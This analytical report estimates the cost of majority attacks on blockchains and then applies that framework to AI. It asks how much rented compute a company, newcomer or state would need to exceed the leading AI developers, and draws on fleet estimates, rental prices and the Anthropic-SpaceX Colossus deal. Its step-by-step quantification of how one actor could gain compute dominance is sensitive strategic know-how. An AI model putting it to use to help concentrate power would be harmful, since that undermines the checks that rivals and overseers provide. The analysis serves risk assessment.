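The other term, the fall in the coin's price, seems to have been close to zero. Bitquery's figures imply a price of about $6.94 at the first attack and $7.09 at the second, six days later. Moroz and colleagues found mixed results for other coins. Bitcoin Gold fell after the theft of May 2018 but rose after the attacks of January 2020, and Litecoin Cash barely moved after its attacks in 2019.

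If the coin's price had not changed (Δ = 0), the attack would have cost about $102,000 after rewards, less than 2% of the $5.6 million that the attacker double-spent. If rents had stayed at the same level, the exchange would have had to hold the deposits for about four weeks to make the theft unprofitable. Budish notes that a fall in the coin's price reduces the value of both the rewards and the coins that the attacker takes back. A 10% fall would have taken $560,000 off the value of the 807,260 ETC, far more than the attacker spent on rent.

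### Renting from the network's own miners

An attacker who brings in hashpower from outside needs more than all the honest miners have combined. Joseph Bonneau pointed out in 2016 that an attacker could instead hire miners already on the network, and would then need just over half of its hashpower.

Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, build on this idea. A miner will agree to work for the attacker in return for slightly more than honest mining would have paid. The attacker's chain earns the same rewards per block as the honest one, so the attacker can pass those rewards on and be left with almost no cost. In their model, a premium applies only to hashpower from outside. The net cost is zero if all the hashpower comes from inside, or if outside hashpower is no dearer. (Their κ is the outside price as a multiple of the usual one, so their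 κ = 1 corresponds to κ = 0 here.)

They then show that the cost can be negative. When 51% of the network's hashpower works on the secret chain, its blocks arrive at about half the normal rate, while users keep submitting payments at the normal rate. More payments queue for each block, and the attacker can fill the blocks with the highest-fee ones. A miner could then profit from rewriting history even without stealing anything. An attack using hashpower from outside the network has the opposite effect, because the attacker's blocks arrive faster than normal and fewer high-fee payments are available for each block.

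This result holds only if blocks are already full, the coin keeps its value, and miners will change sides for very little money. The gain is also small where fees are small. Moroz and colleagues put Bitcoin's fees at 0.5% to 2.5% of the newly issued coins in a typical block in February 2020. Even if an attacker had doubled those fees, a 3% fall in Bitcoin's price would have wiped out the gain. The more robust conclusion is that hiring a network's own miners can bring the cost of an attack close to zero, so the rent doesn't reliably protect the network.

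### What the owners of the machines stand to lose

The main reply to Bonneau is that an attack could make the coin and the mining equipment worthless, which also explains why Bitcoin miners are reluctant to rent out their machines. Their chips only compute Bitcoin's kind of hash, and do it so efficiently that, according to Budish, all the computers in Amazon's cloud would add only about 0.05% to the network's hashpower. If Bitcoin collapsed, these machines would be nearly worthless. Budish estimates that the whole fleet is worth about $12.5 billion, 2,500 times the $5 million rent for a two-hour attack. An attacker who had to buy machines that then became worthless would need to steal a very large amount to come out ahead.

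A renter, however, returns the machines, so the loss falls on their owners. It deters the attack only if the owners know what the renter is doing and refuse to rent to them. Even if they know, an owner with a thousandth of the hashpower who refuses gives up all of the extra payment and does very little to save the coin. Each owner therefore has a reason to accept, even though all of them might be better off if everyone refused.

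The argument also fails where machines have another use. Ethereum Classic's developers, quoted by ForkLog in late August 2020, put its hashpower at about 3% of Ethereum's, so owners who could switch their machines between the two would have lost little if Ethereum Classic had collapsed.

Finally, some attackers would welcome a collapse because they can bet against a coin before attacking it. As an indication of how much money is available for such bets, Budish notes that in April 2024 open Bitcoin futures contracts were worth about $9 billion on the Chicago exchange CME and about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges. This attacker makes money from Δ, so a network that relies on the threat of its own collapse to deter thieves also becomes more attractive to saboteurs.

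### When the victim can rent too

A victim who can rent hashpower can counterattack instead of depending on the owners' restraint. Moroz and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the two sides take turns reversing each other's work until one gives up and the other keeps the coins.

Each reversal has the same net cost and damages the coin, so the disputed payment loses value with each one. The victim, typically an exchange, also loses some of its reputation if it gives up, while an anonymous thief has no reputation to lose. Suppose the payment is worth $10,000, each reversal costs $5,500 and lowers the value of the coins by $1,000, and the exchange's reputation is worth $1,500.

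| Turn | Who decides | What winning is worth | Worth paying $5,500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | $10,000 | Yes |
| 2 | Victim | $9,000 + $1,500 | Yes |
| 3 | Attacker | $8,000 | Yes |
| 4 | Victim | $7,000 + $1,500 | Yes |
| 5 | Attacker | $6,000 | Yes |
| 6 | Victim | $5,000 + $1,500 | Yes |
| 7 | Attacker | $4,000 | No |

The victim is the last side with a reason to fight, on turn 6. An attacker who thinks ahead will see that paying on turn 5 is pointless because the victim will win on the next turn. Paying on turn 3 is then pointless for the same reason, and so is the original attack, so the attacker stays away and the victim spends nothing. Without the $1,500, the victim would give up on turn 6, and the same reasoning would lead the attacker to strike once and meet no resistance.

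If each reversal lowers the coin's price by a fixed fraction γ of the original price, the threat works when the victim's reputational loss is greater than γ*V*. With a $10,000 payment and a 10% fall per reversal, any reputational loss above $1,000 is enough. A small cost of attack can therefore deter a large theft, which does not follow from the net-cost formula alone.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each round of fighting is less profitable than the last. David Vorick, in an informal analysis that Moroz and colleagues discuss, left out this assumption and concluded that counterattacks would not deter anyone. The coin's price did not always fall after real attacks, as noted above, but the model also works if the price holds and each new reversal costs more than the last. If an attacker robs several exchanges at once, the attacker has more to lose by giving up than any single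 victim does, so the victims may have to fight together.

The practical weakness is that the threat of a counterattack has to be credible. Few victims were equipped to counterattack, and the attacker has to know or suspect that a particular victim is. Bonneau thought that staying ready was too great a burden for people who merely receive payments. In the model nobody fights, so the apparent counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold in February 2020 suggest that at least one attacker did not expect a counterattack.

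### The corresponding questions for AI

Each part of the blockchain calculation raises a question about rented AI compute.

| On a blockchain | Its effect there | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Block rewards (*eB*) | Repay most of the rent | What could a renter earn back from the chips during the rental, and would earning it get in the way of the job? |
| Market impact (κ) | Makes the majority dearer than honest mining | How far would rental prices rise if one customer tried to take most of the available AI chips within days? |
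| Fall in coin price (Δ) | Reduces the rewards and the value of the recovered coins | What would lose value afterwards, and would the loss fall on the renter or on somebody else? |
| Confirmation period (*e*) | Sets the length of the rental | How long would the renter have to stay ahead to finish the job? |
| Honest hashpower (*n*) | Sets the amount to exceed | Could the renter hire chips that rivals are already using, or would they all have to come from elsewhere? |
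| Value of the theft (*V*) | Decides whether the attack pays | What would the renter gain, and could anyone take it back? |
| Retaliation | Deters the attack if the threat is credible | Who could rent in reply, and would they find out in time? |

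## Counting the compute one actor would have to exceed

Anyone can estimate a blockchain's total hashpower from the difficulty of its blocks and how fast they arrive. AI has no equivalent public measure, so an analyst has to add up estimates of each rival's fleet. Epoch AI provides these for the five developers it believes have the most compute, all of them American. Together they used about 6.13 million H100e at the end of 2025. For a majority, an outsider would have needed more than that total, while OpenAI, which probably had the largest fleet, would have needed about 2.64 million more than it had. Both amounts have grown a lot since.

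### What the largest developers use

Epoch AI published the following estimates in September 2026, and they remain the latest complete set:

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
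| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Sum of the medians | 6,127,000 | |

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from indirect evidence. It runs each calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips resembled the mix Nvidia was selling, calculated how many of them that much power could run, and converted the result to H100e. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate based on power.

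Anthropic's figure relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. If its fleet were also 42% as large, it would have had about 0.73 million H100e, below the range in the table. Epoch AI suggests that the bill may have been lower because Anthropic added much of its compute late in the year or because its chips are cheaper. Two Amazon campuses also seem to have supplied Anthropic with 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e of Trainium chips, and it rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

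For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates the AI laboratory's share. The last step involves a lot of guesswork. Meta's laboratory might have had between a third and four fifths of the company's running chips, while systems that recommend posts and advertisements used the rest. SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI's median as 635,000, not 615,000, but the difference changes the total by only 0.3%.

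Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the compute that was running. The upper figure is probably a little too high, because slower installation would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running.

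Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies with the largest fleets, often called the hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares can't be added to the developers' shares because they include many of the same chips. For example, a Trainium chip that Anthropic rents counts toward both Amazon's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use.

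### An outsider

An outsider with no chips of its own needs more than 6.13 million H100e for a majority if it takes none from the five developers' fleets. If 16 million were running, 9.9 million were outside those fleets, so a majority was physically possible, but the outsider would have had to rent 62% of them. If only 12 million were running, about 5.9 million were outside, too few for a majority even if the outsider rented them all.

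The actor could make up the difference with chips from the five developers. Each chip would count twice, because it would add to the actor's total and reduce the developers' total, so closing the shortfall of about 0.25 million would take only 0.13 million chips. An outsider that got all its compute this way would need just over 3.06 million chips, half of what it would need if they came from elsewhere.

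### OpenAI

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, and its four rivals had 4.38 million between them. To match them, OpenAI would have needed to add 2.64 million from outside the group or 1.32 million from its rivals, because each H100e taken from a rival closes the gap by two. It could also have combined the two sources. For example, if it had taken 1 million from its rivals, it would have needed another 0.64 million from elsewhere.

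More generally, a developer needs the combined total of all five minus twice its own fleet. SpaceXAI would have needed 4.90 million from outside, nearly twice as much as OpenAI and not much less than a newcomer would need. A large existing fleet helps in the same way as renting from rivals, because each chip a developer already has counts towards its own total and not towards its rivals'.

### A company that recalls its own chips

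A cloud company doesn't need to rent anything if it can take back chips that it has rented to others. Google is the best example because it has both a large cloud business and a frontier laboratory. It owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were running. Epoch AI's central estimates imply roughly this division:

| Use of Google's running chips | H100e |
|---|---|
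| Google DeepMind, including running its models for customers | 1.6 million |
| Other cloud customers and other developers' models | 1.1 million |
| Google's own advertising, search and other products | 0.7 million |

If Google had recalled all the capacity in the second row and given it to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had about 2.7 million H100e. The other four developers had 4.54 million, but the recall would have reduced that total because Anthropic rents from Google. Anthropic's chips other than Trainium came to at most about 0.7 million, and Amazon supplied some of those. Even if Google had supplied all of them, the four rivals would still have had over 3.8 million. Unless OpenAI or Meta also depended heavily on Google, DeepMind would have had less than the four combined, even if Google had also given it the capacity used for advertising and search.

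But the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's range for Google's running chips extends to 4.55 million, enough to match the other four without taking any capacity from them. Google would also have passed them by installing the chips it already owned, if its rivals had added no capacity. To overtake OpenAI alone, DeepMind needed only 0.16 million more, about a seventh of the capacity Google was providing to other cloud customers.

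Amazon and Microsoft could weaken a rival by taking back the chips they rent out, even if their own laboratories could do little with them. Losing the Trainium chips on Amazon's two campuses would have cut Anthropic's compute roughly in half.

Anthropic treats the recall of rented compute as a business risk. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company's prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has been more explicit, writing that SpaceX could reclaim its compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (Fortune, 2026). That condition is not in the press release about the deal. In *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* (Jain, 2026), Musk says SpaceX might also reclaim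 the compute if capacity became "super tight".

The contracts make a sudden recall difficult. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic, Amended* that either company can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Under the contract, SpaceX could not recall any of this capacity until about April 2027. It would also lose a lot of money, since one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. An owner controls the machines, so it could break the contract and disconnect a customer at once, but it would have to expect to be sued and to lose other customers.

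When an owner takes back computing power it has rented to a competitor, the owner gains what the competitor loses, so their relative position shifts by twice that amount, just as it does when an actor rents from a rival. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, including some 280,000 in Colossus 1, the data centre it rents to Anthropic. Taking Colossus 1 back would improve SpaceXAI's position relative to Anthropic by about 560,000 H100e.

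### Which rivals to count

How much compute an actor would need depends heavily on whom it has to beat. The table uses the December 2025 medians and, for the whole world, the estimate of 12 to 16 million running H100e.

| Rivals to exceed | Newcomer, using chips from elsewhere | Newcomer, using rivals' chips | OpenAI, using chips from elsewhere | OpenAI, using rivals' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
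| The largest single rival | 1.74 million | 1.13 million | Already ahead | Already ahead |
| All the leading developers | 6.13 million | 3.06 million | 2.64 million | 1.32 million |
| Everyone else in the world | Impossible | 6–8 million | Impossible | 4.3–6.3 million |

In the first row, a newcomer using rivals' chips would have to take them from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic until all four had about 1.13 million each. If it took 0.87 million from OpenAI alone, it would match OpenAI but still trail DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's laboratory. OpenAI's lead in that row is uncertain, because its median is only 160,000 above DeepMind's, and DeepMind's true figure could be well above OpenAI's. In the last row, every chip has to come from a rival because nobody is outside that group.

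The largest single rival is the right comparison for a race that only one developer can win, such as being first to finish a particular model. The rivals' combined total matters if they can pool their efforts or if each independently helps restrain the leader. Exceeding the whole world's compute is a much stricter requirement than most arguments about AI rivalry need, since that total includes chips used to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

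If the rival is the United States, the minimum is the same 6.13 million, because all five developers are American. The task is much harder if the rest of the hyperscalers' fleets count too. The hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's compute. All other owners together had 29%, and to pass the hyperscalers they would have needed to rent another 21% of the world total from them. That is 2.5 to 3.4 million H100e, assuming that the hyperscalers had the same share of running chips as of chips sold. This figure underestimates the amount needed to pass the whole country, because CoreWeave, SpaceX and many smaller American companies also own AI chips.

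A comparison with China is much less certain. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments by the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total for the five chipmakers it covers. OpenAI's fleet equals about 13 quarters of shipments at that rate. But Chinese companies also own American chips and can rent compute abroad, so Huawei's output alone is a poor measure of how much compute they can use.

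### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI's data on users covers only American developers so far, although Epoch AI considers the leading Chinese laboratories competitive enough to include. Its ownership data has a category for China, but Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Chips that a Chinese developer rents from a foreign data centre would therefore not count towards China's total.

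Government compute is also hard to find in the data. National laboratories are part of a large "Other" category, along with smaller cloud companies and businesses that buy their own chips. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments support to further national interests, but companies seem to own most of those chips. The data also wouldn't show a government's power to direct private companies, which could matter more than the chips it owns.

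*AI Chip Sales* leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI believes are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. It also does not subtract retired chips, which is reasonable while the stock is growing so quickly that old chips are a small part of it.

The total also depends on whether it includes chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI excludes these chips for OpenAI, where they could add up to 25% to the company's total, but includes them for Anthropic, where they make up roughly 10% of the company's total. Including them for both would raise the five-developer total to as much as 6.56 million, while excluding them for both would lower it to about 6.0 million. Neither change would affect the argument much.

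### How precise the threshold is

The low ends of the five developers' ranges add up to 4.26 million H100e, and the high ends add up to 8.79 million. These totals are too extreme to use as a 90% range, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either one. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million. The same assumption gives a range of about 1.7 to 4.0 million for the extra compute OpenAI needed from outside the group. The two ranges are about equally wide, so the uncertainty is much larger relative to the extra compute than to the total.

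The errors are not really independent. Google's and Meta's figures both depend on how long new chips take to install, so a mistake about that time would move both in the same direction and widen the range. Other mistakes cancel out in the total. If Epoch AI has credited DeepMind with chips that Google was renting to Anthropic, the total for the five is still correct, but the amounts that DeepMind and Anthropic each need are wrong.

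All these figures measure peak speed, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much of the time the chips are busy or how efficiently they run. This makes no difference if the renter and its rivals achieve the same fraction of peak speed. But if the rivals achieve 40% and the renter only 30%, the renter would need a third more chips, or about 8.2 million instead of 6.13 million. A newcomer would probably be less efficient at first. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building the software that distributes its work across different kinds of chip.

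For some purposes, the threshold should be lower because rivals use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, or around 0.9 million H100e. DeepMind may have used around a million, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic uses a larger share for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If Anthropic used 60% of its fleet for research in 2025, the three companies used about 2.6 million of their 4.5 million H100e for research.

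A renter who wanted only to do more research than these three could start with the lower figure. However, rivals that noticed could move chips from serving customers to research, accepting slower products and lost sales. The full total is therefore the safer threshold for any job long enough for them to react.

### The threshold in late 2026

The December 2025 figures are a year old, and the threshold is now much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's AI compute to roughly triple over the year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's to grow about fourfold. It also cited forecasts that the two companies would each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

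Later evidence is consistent with rapid growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's 2026 capacity at 5 GW, up from 1.4 GW in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's compute costs rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. Its fleet probably grew by a smaller percentage, because $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity on long contracts.

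A rough projection for the end of 2026 quadruples OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets and triples those of DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, assuming the latter two grew as fast as the world's total computing power. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use in mid-2026 and has since begun renting some of its parent company's capacity to Google, so a million is a reasonable guess. The total is about 20 million H100e. OpenAI would have about 7 million and, for a majority, would need another 6.5 million from outside the group or a little over 3 million from its rivals. Until Epoch AI updates its estimates, these are better working figures than the 2025 ones, though much less certain.

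Growth at this pace also raises the threshold during the rental. The projection implies that the five developers' combined fleet grows by about 10% a month, so an outsider who matched it on the first day of a three-month lease would need about a third more compute to still match it on the last day.

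## Estimating how much compute can be rented at short notice

In late 2026, a newcomer with unlimited money could probably have rented between 0.2 and 2 million H100e within a month. By a rough projection, the five leading developers were using about 20 million by then, so the rentable ratio was between 0.01 and 0.1. Nobody publishes how much AI compute is available to rent, so the rental estimate relies on brokers' reports, a few announced deals and assumptions about the rest.

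### Who rents out AI chips, and on what terms

The hyperscalers have the most chips to rent out. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out GPUs. Marketplaces and brokers find customers for owners with spare machines, and some tenants sublet. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes renters in early 2026 dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. The headline of The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that this continued into December, and brokers told the outlet that start-ups were quietly doing it.

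SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys over 100 buyers and sellers each month and arranges some rentals itself. It divides the market by length of contract:

| Contract | Main customers | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand, spot and under 3 months | Anyone | Mostly whatever capacity is left over |
| 3 months to about 3 years | Smaller AI laboratories and companies that build products on AI | Clusters at privately negotiated prices |
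| 4 to 5 years | Leading AI laboratories | Clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts (MW) or more, equal to about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips |

Most rentals run for at least six months. SemiAnalysis gives no percentage for the share rented on demand or on the spot market, and there seems to be no reliable public figure. The short-term market is small partly because providers borrow to buy their chips. A five-year contract with a creditworthy customer gets them a cheaper loan and protects them from falling rents, so they prefer to sign one before the chips arrive.

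Someone who wanted a very large amount quickly would face other obstacles. Large clouds usually limit how many machines a new customer can run, and the customer has to ask for a higher quota. By spring 2026, some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Providers were also asking for more than 20% of the contract's value in advance, even on deals of four years or longer, where such large prepayments had been unusual. On a $12 billion rental, 20% would be $2.4 billion.

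Waiting times varied a lot over the year. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to start before August or September. By early December, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s (about 50,000 H100e) for February 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis's data. Even in this easier market, the wait was about two months.

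### The shortage of 2026 and its prices

Rents rose sharply in early 2026 as businesses began using AI agents heavily. SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These prices understate the shortage, because many customers could not rent GPUs at any price. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding 64 H100s or H200s for a client, and half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers with on-demand machines kept them running to avoid losing them.

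The shortage eased in November. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% that month, the first monthly drop for most of the contracts it tracks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". But prices were still far above their spring levels on most measures.

Measures of GPU rental prices differ. Ornn, which compiles an index from completed rentals, had the B200 at $9.07 in late November, according to SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). A few days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52, from an index it does not name. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two unnamed measures from the same week that are almost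 30% apart. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* compares private trades in April with listed prices.

| Measure | Date | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis index, one-year contracts | March 2026 | H100 $2.35 |
| Private trades reported by Compute Desk | April 2026 | B200 $3.82, B300 $4.03 |
| Listed prices reported by Compute Desk | April 2026 | B200 $5.24, B300 $5.20 |
| Completed neocloud rentals reported by EconoTimes | 16 October 2026 | H100 $2.74 |
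| Median advertised on-demand price reported by EconoTimes | 12–18 October 2026 | H100 $3.53 |
| Ornn index, completed rentals | Late November 2026 | H200 $6.53, B200 $9.07, B300 $10.87 |
| "Implied" prices reported by EconoTimes | 28 November 2026 | H100 $2.95, H200 $6.88, B200 $9.52, B300 $10.85 |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing advertised prices with what customers pay. Large customers negotiate, and providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so the advertised figure can stay the same for months while the machines sell out. Prices also vary with the length of the contract and the type of seller. In spring, customers were competing for B200 spot machines at AWS at $14 an hour, almost four times the average price in private trades in April. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an attempt to get around these differences by blending prices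 from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and surveys. This produces a steadier reference price, but a customer might not find it on offer anywhere.

The size of the cluster also affects the price. Elon Musk, responding to the November figures, said that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising a lot, and that the falls were mainly in clusters of under 5,000 GPUs with slower networks. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has a reason to make them sound scarce. But SpaceX's own small clusters fit the claim: it cut their rents from about $15 to between $10 and $12 per Blackwell GPU, as Parekh reports. (Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300.)

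The price of renting a majority depends on the type of chip. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100e. On 28 November, the H200 cost more than twice as much as the H100. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, so its price that day was about $4 per H100e-hour.

### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

The closest real example of a sudden, very large rental is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX's AI arm had built for its own models. According to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), the data centre contained over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, including H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Epoch AI estimated their combined speed at about 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in May and about 280,000 later.

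Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the company would have access to the capacity "within the month". The company doubled some customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement.

The initial agreement also covered part of a second data centre, Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) gives a total of about 325,000 GPUs for both sites, which implies a price of about $5.27 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 price was $2.35 per GPU-hour in March. Some of SpaceX's chips were newer and more expensive, but Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

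By late September, the deal had grown to a maximum cost of $84.5 billion, according to Anthropic filings reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The prospectus of 10 November raised it to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the last of the capacity in December.

Neither company has published a total in H100e. If the additional $1.85 billion a month pays for Blackwell chips at $10 to $12 an hour, it would rent another 210,000 to 250,000 GPUs. Anthropic would then be renting roughly 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e from SpaceX. That capacity took about seven months to arrive and is only 5% to 6% of the roughly 20 million H100e that a newcomer would have to exceed.

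Colossus 1 was available quickly because it was already running and SpaceX had less use for it. Musk said that SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Both accounts could be true. Few owners have a working data centre of that size that they are willing to give up.

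Listings are a poor guide to the most compute someone could rent. SemiAnalysis had struggled to find 64 GPUs only a month or two before Anthropic obtained 220,000 from one owner. A rich customer can sometimes persuade an owner to release capacity that was never on the market, so an estimate of the rentable ratio should allow for at least one such deal.

Both companies also announced the rental, so rivals knew about the extra capacity while Anthropic was still gaining access to it. They learned more about the price and the notice period when SpaceX and then Anthropic prepared to sell shares and had to disclose large contracts. A private company or a government might have kept such a deal quiet for longer, though Colossus 1 was well known, and its owner's customers and staff would probably have noticed.

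SpaceX could have refused to lease to Anthropic. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and agreed to the lease only after spending time with its staff. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes his explanation that "no one set off my evil detector". This was one person's informal judgement, and other owners might be less selective. But a renter who needs millions of H100e has to rent from a handful of owners, several of whom compete with it, and a few refusals would stop it.

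SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Anthropic's executives had also told analysts that the SpaceX rental would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk disputed this, saying that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted much more capacity, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Even if SemiAnalysis is right, Anthropic still had the 50,000 chips at the end of the year, so the November reports in several outlets that it had handed them back overstate what is known.

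### The bill for a month

At first sight, the rent for a majority is affordable. At the mid-October H100 price of $2.74, the 6.13 million H100e that the five developers used at the end of 2025 would cost:

6.13 million × $2.74 × 24 hours = about $403 million a day

Renting this much compute for thirty days would cost about $12 billion, roughly four times what Anthropic now pays SpaceX each month. A large technology company or a wealthy state could afford that.

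The calculation combines a 2025 quantity with a 2026 price for an older chip. The same 30 days would cost $17 to $18 billion at the late-November B200 price of about $4 per H100e-hour. Thirty days of the 20 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 would cost about $40 billion at the H100 price and nearly $60 billion at the B200 price.

All these totals assume that the renter's demand doesn't affect rents. When someone rented nearly everything on offer to attack Ethereum Classic, the market impact (κ) was about 1, meaning the price roughly doubled. An AI renter would have to go much further, taking all the idle chips and then outbidding people who were already using the rest.

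A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Let *s* be the share of chips outside the five developers' fleets that the renter wants, and suppose that other users give up η% of their chips for every 1% rise in rents. Then

1 + κ = (1 − *s*)^(−1/η)

At the end of 2025, a newcomer needed 62% of the chips outside those fleets, on the higher estimate of how many were running, so *s* = 0.62. Starting from $2.74, the results are:

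| Chips given up for each 1% rise in rents (η) | Multiple of the starting price (1 + κ) | Market impact (κ) | Bill for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.6 | $20 billion |
| 1% | 2.6 | 1.6 | $32 billion |
| 0.5% | 7.0 | 6.0 | $84 billion |

The bottom row probably best matches how users behaved during the shortage. SemiAnalysis reported that customers kept their on-demand machines despite higher prices, and argued that AI tools earned their users five to ten times what the tools cost. Such users would tolerate a large price increase before giving up their machines.

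Even the bottom row is optimistic for the renter because it assumes that every chip is available at a high enough price. Providers have already committed most chips to other customers under long contracts, and can't rent them to a higher bidder without breaching those contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic would also bid against the renter once they noticed. Over a few weeks, the renter would probably run out of available chips before it ran out of money.

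An AI renter also has no block rewards to offset the rent. It might recover a good part of the cost by subletting some of the capacity or selling it as inference, but chips serving other people's requests aren't working on the renter's own job, so they don't help it reach a majority.

### The rentable ratio

The amount available within a month has three main parts. None of the ranges comes from a survey.

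| Source of capacity in late 2026 | Low estimate (H100e) | High estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that lost foreign customers to a new American export rule | 0.1 million | 0.4 million |
| On-demand, spot and sublet chips that are free at a given moment | 0.1 million | 1.0 million |
| A large private deal like the one for Colossus 1 | None | 0.6 million |
| Total | 0.2 million | 2.0 million |

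The first row is the best supported. SemiAnalysis reported that about 300 MW of capacity needed new tenants because of the export rule. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100e in slightly over 300 MW, and the same power could run GB300s totaling about 360,000 H100e. The low estimate allows for chips that have already been rented.

The second row is mostly guesswork. If the world's running chips tripled during 2026, as forecast, about 16 to 28 million H100e were outside the five developers' fleets at the end of the year. The row assumes that between 0.5% and 5% of about 20 million was free. The true share was probably near the bottom of that range in spring and higher by December. The last row ranges from no deal to one twice the size of Colossus 1.

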